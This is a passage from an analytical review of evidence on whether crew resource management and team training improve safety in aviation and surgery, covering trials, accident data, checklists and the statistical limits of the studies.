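The most favourable summary is *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), which pooled sixteen evaluations. Trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5. The training had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. By the usual convention, a large effect means that the average trained person scores higher than about 79 per cent of untrained people, and a medium effect means higher than about 69 per cent.

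Salas, Wilson, Burke and colleagues (2006) had been less positive in *Does crew resource management training work?*, a review of 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, even within a single industry. As in their 2001 review, they could not tell whether CRM had improved safety.

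Both summaries could be right. A pooled average can be large even when individual results are mixed, and researchers can pool only the studies that publish enough figures. Many of the studies were also small and short. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) report in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* that earlier studies of CRM in US naval aviation had about 49 participants on average and took their measurements immediately after the course. All five naval studies of behaviour found an improvement, but none followed the aviators long enough to see whether it lasted.

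The "behaviour" measured in these evaluations also includes general teamwork, such as briefing, sharing out work and cross-checking. A crew can improve at all of these without the first officer becoming any more willing to contradict the captain. This may be why results look so much better in CRM evaluations than in the Boston and Alberta trials, which tested only whether people challenged a senior.

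The same naval evaluation has much larger numbers on the first two levels. Between 2000 and 2008 the Navy collected 51,570 answers to a survey question on whether a squadron's CRM programme was helping performance and safety, and 83 per cent were favourable. However, 85 per cent of answers across the whole survey were favourable, so the figure may reflect how naval aviators fill in surveys more than what they think of CRM. On a short test of CRM concepts, aviators who had not prepared for it got 73 per cent of the answers right. Almost half got the question on decision making wrong, and almost half got the one on keeping track of the situation wrong.

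Line audits, in which observers ride along on ordinary flights, are better evidence about behaviour. Helmreich and colleagues report that audits showed the intended changes when an airline combined its course with full simulator flights and regular refresher training. But airlines were not randomly assigned to training programmes, so those that trained more thoroughly may have had better crews to begin with. Crews also presumably behave better when an observer is sitting behind them.

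Even so, the observers found that a significant percentage of pilots did not follow their CRM training on automation. That training teaches pilots to check each other's changes to the flight computer, and to fly by hand instead of reprogramming it when they are busy.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Helmreich and colleagues ruled out measuring CRM's effect by comparing accident rates with and without it, because accidents are so rare and the courses vary so much.

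Suppose that untrained crews have one accident per million departures and that CRM would cut this by 20 per cent, to 0.8. Researchers compare n million departures by trained crews with n million by untrained ones. The number of accidents in each group will vary by chance, roughly as a Poisson distribution does, with a variance equal to its average. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is then the square root of (1 + 0.8)/n. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the true difference of 0.2 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as this error. Solving for n gives

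n = 2.8² × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² = 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04 ≈ 353

so each group needs about 353 million departures.

*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) covers US airline accidents from 1983 to 2002. Its rates imply about 170 million flights over that period, with about 11 million a year by the end. At that rate, the comparison of trained and untrained crews would take 64 years, and half of all crews would have to go untrained throughout. If researchers had split all 170 million flights into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only a fall in accidents of about 39 per cent or more.

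Counting less serious events is of limited help. The NTSB's definition of an accident includes any event that seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, and Baker and colleagues found 3.3 of these per million flights. At that rate, the number of flights needed would fall to about 107 million in each group. But these accidents include ground vehicles hitting parked aircraft and people being hurt in turbulence, which better teamwork in the cockpit would seldom prevent. Poor crew interaction played a part in only 27 of the 558 accidents the researchers analysed. Preventing all 27 would have reduced the total by less than 5 per cent, which is far harder to detect than a fall of 20 per cent.

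Even an enormous sample could not show that CRM made flying safer, because airlines did not adopt it at random. An experiment is hardly possible now. O'Connor and colleagues considered withholding the training from some naval squadrons as a comparison, but judged that commanders were very unlikely to agree and that it would be unethical. Researchers are left comparing earlier years with later ones, when much else had changed.

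### Three attempts with accident data

Baker and colleagues looked for changes in the kinds of error behind accidents. An experienced commercial pilot read all 558 reports and classified any pilot error. One example of poor crew interaction was a hard landing after an unstable approach, in which the copilot twice urged the captain to go around and the captain ignored him. (Under the two-challenge rule, the copilot should then have taken the controls.)

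| Accidents per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 | −68% |
| Poor decisions | 6.2 | 1.8 | −71% |
| Mishandled wind or runway conditions | 2.5 | 0.54 | −78% |
| Any pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 | −40% |
| Aircraft standing still | 2.5 | 6.0 | +140% |
| All accidents | 34 | 33.7 | −1% |

Accidents involving poor crew interaction became less common, as one would expect if CRM worked, and Baker and colleagues think CRM was probably an important factor. But the rates correspond to only about nine such accidents in the first five years and five in the last five, when there were many more flights. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a fall that large about one time in thirty, so the fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

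Errors in handling wind and runway conditions fell by even more, and these depend much less on whether a junior feels able to speak. This suggests that something else was making pilots generally less prone to error, which could also explain some of the improvement in crew interaction. But carelessness and clumsy handling of the aircraft showed no trend. CRM courses also teach decision making, and poor decisions fell by about as much as poor crew interaction.

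The flat overall rate is weak evidence against CRM because accidents to aircraft standing at the gate or being pushed back rose, offsetting the fall in pilot errors. Accidents also became less deadly. The captain died in 11.8 per cent of them in the first five years and 1.6 per cent in the last five.

Rudari, Spence and colleagues, members of a Purdue University student group, tested CRM policy more directly in *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*. They searched the NTSB's database for accidents and lesser incidents whose stated causes contained words associated with CRM failures, such as poor communication or teamwork. They then used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in a rate before and after a policy change, with breaks at about 1990 and 1999. The rate of CRM-related events peaked at 10.11 per million departures in 1997 and later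 fell. The students concluded that the policy had a significant effect, but only after a delay.

That reading is generous. If a rate rises after a policy begins and falls a decade later, the policy may have worked slowly, or it may have done nothing while something else lowered the rate. Nobody can tell which happened without comparing airlines that were not subject to the policy. The students also used a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

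Their use of keywords to find cases is a greater worry. Their peak rate for CRM-related events alone is about three times Baker's rate for all accidents in the mid-1990s. They also counted incidents, which explains some of the gap, but the keywords probably caught many events that had little to do with teamwork. Investigators learned the vocabulary of CRM at the same time as airlines, so reports from the 1990s may contain more of the keywords even if crews were behaving no worse. The two studies used the same agency's records and found opposite trends for much of the same period. The cockpit recordings that Noort and colleagues studied don't settle the disagreement, because listening seemed to improve after 1981 while speaking up fell.

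In the third attempt, O'Connor and colleagues analysed 238 serious accidents to US Navy and Marine Corps helicopters and tactical jets between 1997 and 2007. "Serious" meant a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or more than a million dollars of damage. They simulated 10,000 histories in which the underlying accident rate never changed. The real yearly numbers varied no more than the simulated ones, either for all accidents or for those that involved a CRM failure. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that CRM had an effect on accidents.

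This does not show that CRM had no effect. The Navy had introduced CRM in the late 1980s, so every crew in the sample had taken the training. If CRM had halved accidents by 1995 and kept them there, the rate would have been just as steady. The sample was also too small to show a modest improvement. Even a direct comparison of the first and second halves of the period would have had a good chance of detecting a fall only if it was about 30 per cent or more.

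More worryingly, the share of naval accidents that involved a CRM failure rose from 45 per cent in a study of 1986 to 1990 to 56 per cent in one of 1990 to 1996 and 69 per cent in the latest data. Crews may have become worse at working together, but the share would also rise if accidents from other causes became rarer. For example, if accidents with a CRM failure stayed at ten a year while the others fell from 12 to 4.5, the share would rise from 45 to 69 per cent. Investigators who have been taught about CRM may also be more likely to identify failures of it. Earlier naval studies disagreed too, with one reporting fewer accidents from aircrew error after the training and another finding no change.

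### Other reasons why flying became safer

Ground-proximity warnings sound an alarm when an aircraft is flying towards high ground. They would catch the wrong-waypoint error that Helmreich's group used to explain CRM, so a crew may now survive even if the first officer keeps quiet. Collision alarms give the same protection to aircraft on converging courses. Baker and colleagues also credit cockpit displays that show pilots where bad weather is and exactly where they are relative to the runway. Stronger and less flammable aircraft let more people survive crashes, and more reliable engines give crews fewer emergencies in which to make mistakes.

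The effect of simulators is harder to separate from that of CRM. Pilots use simulators to practise handling engine failures and bad weather, and CRM instructors use the same sessions to teach teamwork. An airline that joined the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program in the 1990s had to give its crews both, so a later improvement in its safety could have come from either.

The law on who may be a first officer has also changed. Ambrosi, testifying to Congress for a pilots' union, described rules that require both pilots of an airliner to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of licence. First officers must also have a type rating, a qualification on the particular aircraft. The rules, in force since 2013, added training in flying with another pilot and in recovering from a stall. These rules, rather than CRM, may explain any recent improvement in safety, but they may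 also help crews in the way CRM is supposed to. A first officer with the same certificate as the captain has better reason to trust his own reading of the instruments, which raises p in the formula for speaking up.

### Pilots who slipped back, and pilots who never agreed

The effect of CRM training on attitudes tends to fade. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots again several years after their first training and found that acceptance of its basic ideas had slipped at two large US airlines, even though the pilots had taken refresher courses. The researchers suspected that managers had not supported the training and that the senior pilots who check crews on the line had not reinforced it. They also wondered whether offering the course to a wider audience, or turning its advice into procedures, had obscured its purpose.

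The naval surveys show no such decline between 2000 and 2008. The comparison with the airline surveys is loose, because the Navy asked whoever was serving at the time whether the programme was useful, whereas the airline surveys covered the ideas themselves. But naval aviators receive ground training and an assessed flight every year, so practice may have helped.

Even after the training, naval aviators accepted that stress affects their colleagues but still tended to think that they were as effective in an emergency as on a normal flight. The airline pilots in the Texas surveys also tended to think this about themselves after training. A captain who believes this has little reason to ask for help when he most needs it.

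In every airline, a small group of pilots rejected CRM from the start. Colleagues and managers know who they are, and call them "cowboys", "boomerangs" or, in Australia, "drongos". Remedial training has had little effect on them. Helmreich and colleagues hoped that these pilots would find it harder to dismiss a course about managing error than one about getting along, but they had no data to test this.

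Some resistance fades when the course suits the people taking it. Fighter and attack crews, many of whom fly alone, thought less of naval CRM than other aviators did in the early 2000s. The Navy had begun tailoring the course to them in 2000, and by 2003 their views had largely caught up with those of other aviators, with the biggest change among senior officers. American courses that met resistance abroad may also have been poorly suited to the people taking them.

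Captains who won't listen matter more than their numbers suggest, because a first officer is in most danger when flying with one. These captains are too few to have much effect on the averages that evaluations report, and a course can raise an average by improving captains who were already fairly willing to listen. If any chief pilot can name the captains who won't listen, as Helmreich and colleagues say, the remedy may be to reconsider who should command an aircraft rather than to train them further.

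### The rules and the collision over Washington

The FAA has required US airlines to provide CRM training since 1995. It later proposed the same for charter operators, including those that fly with a single pilot, according to Defense Daily, and adopted that rule in 2011. Airline pilots, flight attendants and dispatchers must complete the course before they start work and regularly afterwards. Many airlines had been running courses for years before 1995, which is another reason that comparing accidents before and after any one date means little. European regulators offer airlines an optional scheme called NOTECHS for scoring pilots' teamwork, which operators can adapt.

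On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest recent accident in the United States, and it had little to do with cockpit hierarchy. According to the NTSB's final report, summarised in WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the path of landing aircraft and had failed to review it or act on recommendations to reduce the risk. One controller was covering two positions, and the Army had not taught its pilots how inaccurate an altimeter can be.

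Communication still failed. The controller told the helicopter crew to look out for the jet, and they confirmed that they could see it, but they may have been looking at another aircraft. According to Boston 25 News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision*, the Army's own report identified two broken radio transmissions as the most important contributing factor and concluded that the controller should have told the crew exactly where the jet was. The crew needed someone to check that both sides meant the same aircraft, rather than the courage to contradict a superior. CRM also teaches this kind of check, but a course on assertiveness would not have. The regulator also failed to heed data and recommendations it already had about the danger.

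### The dispute of 2025

Later in 2025 the comedian Nathan Fielder made the authority gradient a subject of national debate. In the second season of his HBO series *The Rehearsal*, he used crash transcripts to argue that first officers are afraid to correct their captains. According to The Hill's *Nathan Fielder says FAA's pushback to 'The Rehearsal' claims is 'dumb'*, he described poor communication between the two pilots as apparently "the number one contributing factor to aviation crashes in history". He wanted much deeper training, and John Goglia, a former NTSB member who appeared in the series, supported him.

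The FAA replied that it requires CRM training and analyses reports from airlines' safety programmes, and that it "does not have data which supports these claims". Fielder, who had qualified to fly the Boeing 737 while making the series, called the reply "dumb" and said the training consisted of someone showing a slide that tells co-pilots to speak up. The Daily Beast quotes his broader complaint that investigators work hard to stop a technical fault from causing a second crash, while miscommunication between pilots keeps happening.

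Fielder's historical claim goes further than the evidence. *Safety in satire*, from AOPA, the US association of private aircraft owners and pilots, points out that many of the crashes he cites involved foreign airlines, which the FAA does not regulate. It also counts 419 accidents to US airlines between 2008 and 2014, of which 68 (16 per cent) involved a problem with a decision or action. That category is a poor measure of deference, because it includes pilots who left out a step and misses cases where a first officer stayed silent but investigators classified the accident differently. The NTSB's 1994 review is better evidence for Fielder. It found unchallenged errors in most of the accidents it covered, but it included only accidents to which the crew had contributed.

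The FAA's reply was no stronger. The fact that every pilot takes a course shows only attendance, which doesn't reach even the first of Kirkpatrick's levels. The reporting programmes it mentioned depend largely on people describing what went wrong, and a first officer who kept a worry to himself on a flight that landed safely may have nothing to report. We would expect these sources to contain no data on pilots staying silent, whether that is rare or common.

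Fielder has a point about the quality of the training, though he exaggerates it. Airline crews also practise together in simulators. He now ferries empty 737s, so he may not have been through a large airline's full programme. But the trials of speaking up suggest that telling people to be assertive has little effect by itself. Nearly twenty years earlier, Salas and colleagues had asked for a mandate, resources and access to data to help show which courses work.

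The series has had some effect in Washington, but on pilots' mental health rather than CRM. Upworthy's *Nathan Fielder became obsessed with pilots' mental health* reports that the Senate passed two bills in September 2026 on mental health support for pilots and the medicines they may take without losing their certification. Both still needed a vote in the House of Representatives.

Many airlines routinely download flight data from their aircraft, so they could study CRM without waiting for crashes, by counting unstable approaches and how many ended in a go-around. If crews now go around on 5 per cent of unstable approaches and a better course would raise this to 10 per cent, the same method as before shows that detecting the change would take about 430 unstable approaches in each group, compared with 353 million departures for the accident rate. An airline could train half its crews first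 and compare them with the rest. The flight data would show whether the course changed what crews did on unstable approaches, where a challenge matters, but not who had spoken or whether the captain had decided to go around without prompting.

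## Has team training reduced deaths and errors in surgery?

Surgical deaths have fallen in hospitals that trained their operating teams, but also in hospitals that did not. When researchers chose at random which hospitals to train, trained and untrained hospitals improved about equally. Team training may still save some lives, but probably far fewer than the best-known results suggest.

Surgery should be easier to study than aviation because deaths are far more common. In the US hospitals described below, about 15 in every 1,000 patients died within a month of a major operation. Researchers could detect a 20 per cent fall in that rate with about 23,000 operations in each group, by the same method that gave 353 million departures for airlines. But as in aviation, safety has been improving for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after a new programme gives only weak evidence of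 its effect.

### The veterans' hospitals

The strongest evidence for team training comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations at 108 of its hospitals over three years. During that time, 74 of the hospitals began a team training programme, and the other 34 were still waiting for it.

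Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Instructors taught them to challenge one another over safety risks, recognise warning signs, and step back and reassess. Afterwards the teams had to use a checklist to guide a briefing before operations and a debriefing after them. The trainers interviewed each team by telephone four times over the following year to coach it and ask how much of the training it was putting into practice.

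Deaths within 30 days fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. Both groups finished at the same rate, so the trained hospitals' larger fall comes entirely from their higher starting rate.

That pattern could be due to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. An average hospital in the study contributed about 850 operations and 14 deaths a year, and chance alone would typically move the number of deaths up or down by nearly four. By a rough calculation, chance accounted for about half the variation in death rates between hospitals. If it also accounted for half of the gap between the groups, which was two deaths per 1,000 operations,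 the gap would have shrunk by one without any training. The trained hospitals' extra improvement would then be one death per 1,000 instead of two.

Neily and colleagues did not pick hospitals for their bad results, since the training team did not have the death rates when it drew up the schedule. To deal with the unequal start, they estimated how likely each hospital was to receive the training, given its earlier deaths and complications, size and location. They then sorted the hospitals into four bands by this likelihood and compared trained with untrained hospitals inside each band, where the starting death rates were nearly equal. This is a good answer to regression to the mean, because two hospitals with equally bad years should recover by about the same amount.

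Before matching, the trained hospitals' decline was about two and a half times that of the untrained ones, but matching reduced the ratio to about one and a half, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.1. If the matched untrained hospitals improved by 7 per cent, the trained ones improved by 10 or 11 per cent, saving about one more life in every 2,000 operations than the untrained ones. The matching was also rough, because there were only 34 untrained hospitals across four bands. In the lowest band, the trained hospitals had about twice as many sampled operations as the untrained ones.

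*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later systematic review, overstates the fall in deaths at the trained hospitals, giving it as almost 50 per cent. Deaths fell by 18 per cent, and the 50 per cent figure is how much larger the decline was than in the matched hospitals.

### Does more training save more lives?

Neily and colleagues also argue from a dose-response relationship. Deaths fell further the longer a hospital had spent in the programme, by 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional three months. Regression to the mean should lower deaths as much in a hospital with three months of training as in one with a year, so it is hard to see how it would produce a steady gradient.

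However, the gradient includes the baseline year, when all 74 hospitals had zero quarters of training. Part of it is therefore the same before-and-after fall that regression to the mean could have produced. A cleaner test would leave out the baseline and compare hospitals that had spent one, two, three or four quarters in the programme, but each of these groups had only 14 to 24 hospitals.

Hospitals with more quarters of training had also started earlier, and regional directors had ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were. A hospital that is ready early may have better managers and be improving anyway. The same objection applies to the study's finding that hospitals holding briefings and debriefings for more of their operations had fewer deaths. Staff reported their own use of briefings and debriefings, and a well-run department probably both briefs more often and loses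 fewer patients. The dose-response results make chance a less likely explanation, but they do little to rule out better management.

Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, used data from the same study and reported fewer complications as well as fewer deaths. This extends the finding to other kinds of harm but is not an independent test, because any bias in which hospitals were trained early would affect both results.

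### The French trial

Duclos and colleagues (2016) removed that bias by randomly assigning 16 French hospitals to team training and 15 to carry on as before. The hospitals had already introduced a surgical checklist, so the trial tested what training in CRM and in using the checklist would add. Between 2011 and 2013, the researchers counted major adverse events, including deaths, among 22,779 patients in the 30 days after surgery.

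Major adverse events fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per cent of patients in the trained hospitals, a drop of more than a third, and from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent in the untrained hospitals, a drop of nearly a third. Without the untrained hospitals for comparison, the researchers could have credited training with the whole drop in the trained ones. Ten hospitals improved significantly during the trial, five in each group.

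| | US veterans' hospitals | French trial |
|---|---|---|
| How hospitals came to be trained first | Scheduling and readiness | Chosen at random |
| What the researchers counted | Deaths per 1,000 operations | Major adverse events per 100 patients |
| Trained hospitals | 17 to 14 | 8.8 to 5.5 |
| Untrained hospitals | 15 to 14 | 7.9 to 5.4 |
| Change in trained hospitals relative to untrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |

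In both studies, the trained hospitals started with worse results than the untrained ones and finished level with them. The French study assigned hospitals to training at random, so the starting gap there arose by chance, and such a gap can easily close without training.

The bottom row shows the trained hospitals' change divided by the untrained hospitals' change, so a figure below 1 favours training. The two studies, which people often cite against each other, have nearly the same result. The French figure has a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.21. The published figures for the veterans' hospitals imply a range of roughly 0.75 to 1.04 before any matching. Both results are compatible with training preventing about a tenth of the harm, or none of it.

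*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* gives the French trial a ratio of 0.81 for deaths, with a range of 0.38 to 1.72, which is too wide to show whether the training reduced them. The review attributes the lack of a difference to flawed methods, especially that staff and assessors knew which hospitals had received the training. That knowledge would normally make the training look better than it was. It could hide a real effect only if the untrained hospitals tried harder because they knew their results were being recorded. This is possible, since those hospitals did improve a great deal.

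### Training, redesign or both

A team can communicate well and still work in a badly organised theatre, so McCulloch, Morgan and colleagues, in *Combining Systems and Teamwork Approaches to Enhance the Effectiveness of Safety Improvement*, tested whether it helps to improve teamwork and organisation together. They ran five controlled studies in British hospitals and observed 453 operations. One study used team training alone. Two redesigned the work alone, either by writing standard operating procedures or by using "lean", the Toyota method of finding and removing faults in a process. The other two combined team training with one of these redesign methods.

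Observers scored teamwork on a surgical version of the NOTECHS scheme for pilots. They also counted glitches, departures from the normal course of an operation that could reduce its quality or speed, such as a surgeon reaching for an electrical cutting tool that wasn't plugged in.

Training alone improved teamwork but did not reduce glitches, and combining training with redesign worked best. The researchers' published accounts are inconsistent about what redesign achieved without training. The journal article reports that redesign alone improved teamwork and technical performance, but concludes that no single approach improved technical performance. *Safer delivery of surgical services* (McCulloch, Morgan and colleagues, 2016), the report to the funder, says that neither form of redesign improved team performance, and that only training plus lean greatly improved both teamwork and technical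 performance.

Morgan, Hadi and colleagues (2015) tested training alone in *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*. Retired airline pilots taught the staff of two orthopaedic theatres for six hours, then coached them at work for six weeks. The teams' average score rose from 71.6 to 75.4 out of 96, almost entirely because the nurses improved; the surgeons' scores did not change significantly. But glitches also rose, from 7.2 to 10.2 an hour, and the share of patients with complications rose from 21.5 to 26.8 per cent. In the hospital's control theatre, that share fell slightly.

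Morgan and colleagues reject the explanation that staff seemed to have more problems because they pointed out more of them, since the observers had learned to score speaking up as good teamwork and not as a distraction. Regression to the mean, which also weakens the veterans' result, may be a better explanation. The trained theatres started with far fewer glitches than the control theatre, which had 10.3 an hour, and finished about level with it, so here regression to the mean would make the training look harmful. The difference between the two groups' changes in glitches was also small enough to be due to chance.

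Combining training with redesign probably did better because they deal with different parts of the same problem. If nobody has plugged in the cutting tool, a trained nurse may mention it sooner, but the surgeon still has to wait. A new routine in which one person checks the equipment before the patient arrives prevents the delay, but it works only if staff follow it and report when it fails, which training encourages. This explanation is an inference from the results and from how the two methods work. Each approach had only one study, so differences between the hospitals could also explain part of the result.

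The programme showed no benefit for patients, and McCulloch and colleagues say a much larger study would be needed to show one. Any benefit may also need continued support to last. Morgan and colleagues report that in their earlier study, which had no control group, training reduced technical errors, but the effect wore off quickly once the trainers stopped supporting the team. In a study by Forse and colleagues, included in the systematic review, the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent nine months after team training, then rose to 1.5 per cent a year later.

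### Checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is much cheaper than a team training course. The team stops before the first incision for a "time-out" to confirm the patient, the operation and the main risks, and again at the end for a "sign-out".

*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by 47 per cent when Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals. The paper calls the study randomised, but Neily and colleagues point out that it had no control group. Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, whereas the French researchers also studied hospitals that had not received the training.

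Results from later studies vary widely. The table draws on the cardiac surgery paper and two reviews, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* and *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*.

| Where | Change in deaths | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery at one teaching hospital | −62% | Reported as a clear effect |
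| Eight hospitals (Haynes) | −47% | Reported as a clear effect |
| All acute hospitals in Scotland | −37% | Yes |
| One Australian centre | −23% | Reported as a clear effect |
| Orthopaedic surgery in Britain, 965 operations | −16% | No |
| Hospitals in Ontario | −8.5% | No |
| US study of 6,935 operations | +11% | No |

Some of this scatter is to be expected, because the studies are small and deaths are rare. If 1 per cent of patients die, researchers need nearly 150,000 operations in each group to detect a fall to 0.9 per cent. With 5,000 operations before the checklist and 5,000 after, only an observed fall of more than a third would be statistically significant. Small studies that report a significant benefit have therefore almost certainly overstated it, and those that report none provide little evidence about whether the checklist works.

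The results probably also depend on which hospitals take part. Tschan, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes*, note that checklists have worked most consistently in hospitals that volunteered. These hospitals are likely to have a surgeon who believes in the checklist and makes sure people use it.

Morgan and colleagues' study of British operating theatres shows that untrained teams can attempt a time-out without doing it properly. By the end of the study, both the trained and the control theatres attempted one before every observed operation. The trained teams did it properly, with everyone present, taking part and sharing all the information, in 23 of 25 operations, compared with 2 of 10 for the control team. Counting only attempts would have shown full compliance in both. If a government orders every hospital to use a checklist,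 many may comply as the control team did, which is one possible reason for Ontario's small effect.

The best evidence in favour of checklists comes from Scotland, where researchers had a comparison group. The death rate among surgical patients fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general rise in the quality of Scottish hospitals cannot explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and surgeons and anaesthetists may have changed other things at the same time.

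### A pause during the operation

Tschan and colleagues studied a briefing that comes closer to a direct invitation to speak up. Surgeons at four Swiss centres learned to use a natural break in the operation to tell the team how it was going, what came next and what might go wrong, and then to ask for questions and observations. The briefing is called the StOP? protocol, for status, objectives, problems and questions. The study covered 8,256 patients and compared the nine months before the protocol's introduction with the nine months after.

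Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.1 per cent, and unplanned repeat operations fell from 6.4 to 4.8 per cent. Wound infections, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, hardly changed. They suggest that infections may depend mostly on communication among the people working at the wound, whereas the briefing mainly helps those outside the sterile area, such as the anaesthetist. But they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

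Deaths seem to follow a dose-response pattern. In the second period, 17 (0.7 per cent) of the 2,403 patients whose operation included a recorded briefing died. Among the other 1,523 patients, 25 (1.6 per cent) died, the same rate as before the briefings began. However, surgeons chose when to use the protocol. About three-quarters of the operations with a recorded briefing were planned in advance, compared with about half of the rest, and emergency patients are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a benefit, but no adjustment can fully account for a surgeon's sense that there is no time for a briefing.

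Tschan and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no untrained hospitals for comparison. Adverse events in the French control group fell by nearly a third in a similar length of time. The Swiss group has since begun a randomised trial with deaths as the main outcome. The trial was still recruiting at 13 sites in November 2025, according to its Decentrialz listing, *STOP?*.

### Pooled results and newer trials

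Combining studies does not solve the problem, because few of them measured what happened to patients. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, pooled twenty evaluations from acute hospital care. Staff rated the courses 4.25 out of 5. The average trained person scored higher than about 85 per cent of untrained people on knowledge and about 89 per cent on behaviour, although attitudes hardly changed. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted. As with pilots, there is much more evidence for the early levels of Kirkpatrick's scheme than for the last.

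New Zealand has since tried to train most of the country's operating theatre staff. Its NetworkZ programme brings a simulated patient into the hospital's own theatre, where the usual team spends half a day practising three emergencies. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* reports that the instructors strongly emphasise psychological safety. This is much closer to airline crew training than a day in a classroom is, and the speaking-up trials suggested that training the usual team together might matter.

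The researchers introduced the programme to the country's 20 health districts in four yearly stages, choosing the first group themselves and drawing the later ones at random. Districts still waiting could serve as controls for those already trained. The main measure was the number of days in the 90 after surgery that a patient spent alive and out of hospital, which falls if the patient dies or has a long stay. Across 436,785 operations it rose by 0.12 days, or about three hours. The researchers could not separate the effect of training from other changes over those years, including the COVID-19 pandemic, because more of the trained operations came late in the study.

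The training also reached fewer people than planned. ANZCTR, the registry for trials in Australia and New Zealand, lists a target of more than 6,000 staff. About 41 per cent of an estimated 3,800 eligible staff took part. If trained staff had been assigned to operations at random, everyone in a theatre team of six would have been trained in about one operation in 200. Staff who answered a survey rated their teamwork about a third of a point higher afterwards on a five-point scale, but observers watching teams go through the checklist saw no important change.

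*Mono-Professional Simulation-Based Obstetric Training in a Low-Resource Setting* describes a randomised trial at a very busy labour ward in Uganda that also included teamwork skills in simulation training. Deaths of mothers and babies did not change. But only the junior doctors took the course, not the midwives who worked beside them, so the trial provides little evidence about training whole teams.

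### What speaking up contributes

All the programmes with data on patient outcomes combined speaking up with briefings, checklists or both, so the effect of speaking up can't be separated from the rest. The veterans' hospitals taught staff to challenge one another, but they also required briefings, debriefings and a checklist, and trainers followed up for a year. If the programme did save lives, any of these could be the reason.

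Most of the examples the veterans' hospitals gave their trainers concern the briefing. Teams discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners, that another needed a heart assessment before surgery, or that equipment or an implant was missing. In debriefings they arranged to repair broken instruments and order spares. None of these examples required a nurse to tell a surgeon he was wrong. In their final interviews, two-thirds of the trained hospitals reported better efficiency, but fewer than half reported better communication.

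Briefings may still work partly because people speak up. A checklist question about blood thinners helps only if the person who knows the answer gives it, even when that answer means cancelling the surgeon's first case. The veterans' training used briefings to encourage everyone to voice safety concerns during the operation, and the trial of discouraging and encouraging surgeons suggests that starting this way can matter a great deal.

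But briefings can improve without staff speaking up more. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a review of a decade's research, includes a study in which briefing and collaboration were among the areas that improved most, while speaking up, expressing disagreement and discussing errors got worse. Such a hospital might well lose fewer patients, because its teams would find problems such as a missing implant before the first incision, but the fall in deaths would not be evidence that juniors had become more willing to speak up.

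The French trial comes closest to separating the effect of training from that of the checklist, since the hospitals already had the checklist and only half received the training. The training made no detectable difference, but it taught checklist use as well as CRM, so even this trial did not test speaking up alone.

A cleaner trial would randomly assign hospitals to four groups: briefings with a checklist, training in speaking up, both, or neither. Since most hospitals now use a checklist, a realistic version would improve the briefings in half the hospitals and add the speaking-up training in half of each group. If 5.5 per cent of patients suffer a major adverse event, as in the French hospitals after training, the trial would need about 51,000 patients in total to detect a one-tenth reduction in that rate from the speaking-up training. That is three times as many as the French researchers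 followed after their training began. The trial would need even more because patients in the same hospital share its surgeons and habits.

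## Does urgency make teams more deferential, and when does hierarchy help?

Juniors tend to defer to a senior person more readily once something has gone wrong, whereas a briefing before surgery takes place before that point. The common belief that leaders under stress also stop listening has weaker support. Hierarchy slightly harms the average team, but it probably helps when a team has minutes to act on an unclear problem, as long as the person in charge still hears what the others know. Very little of the evidence concerns urgency that lasts for years.

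### What stress should do to a crew

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that a threat to vital interests affects individuals, groups and organisations in similar ways. People take in less information, and control shifts to a smaller number of senior people. Both changes push them towards the response they have practised most. They base this argument on a review of earlier research, not new data.

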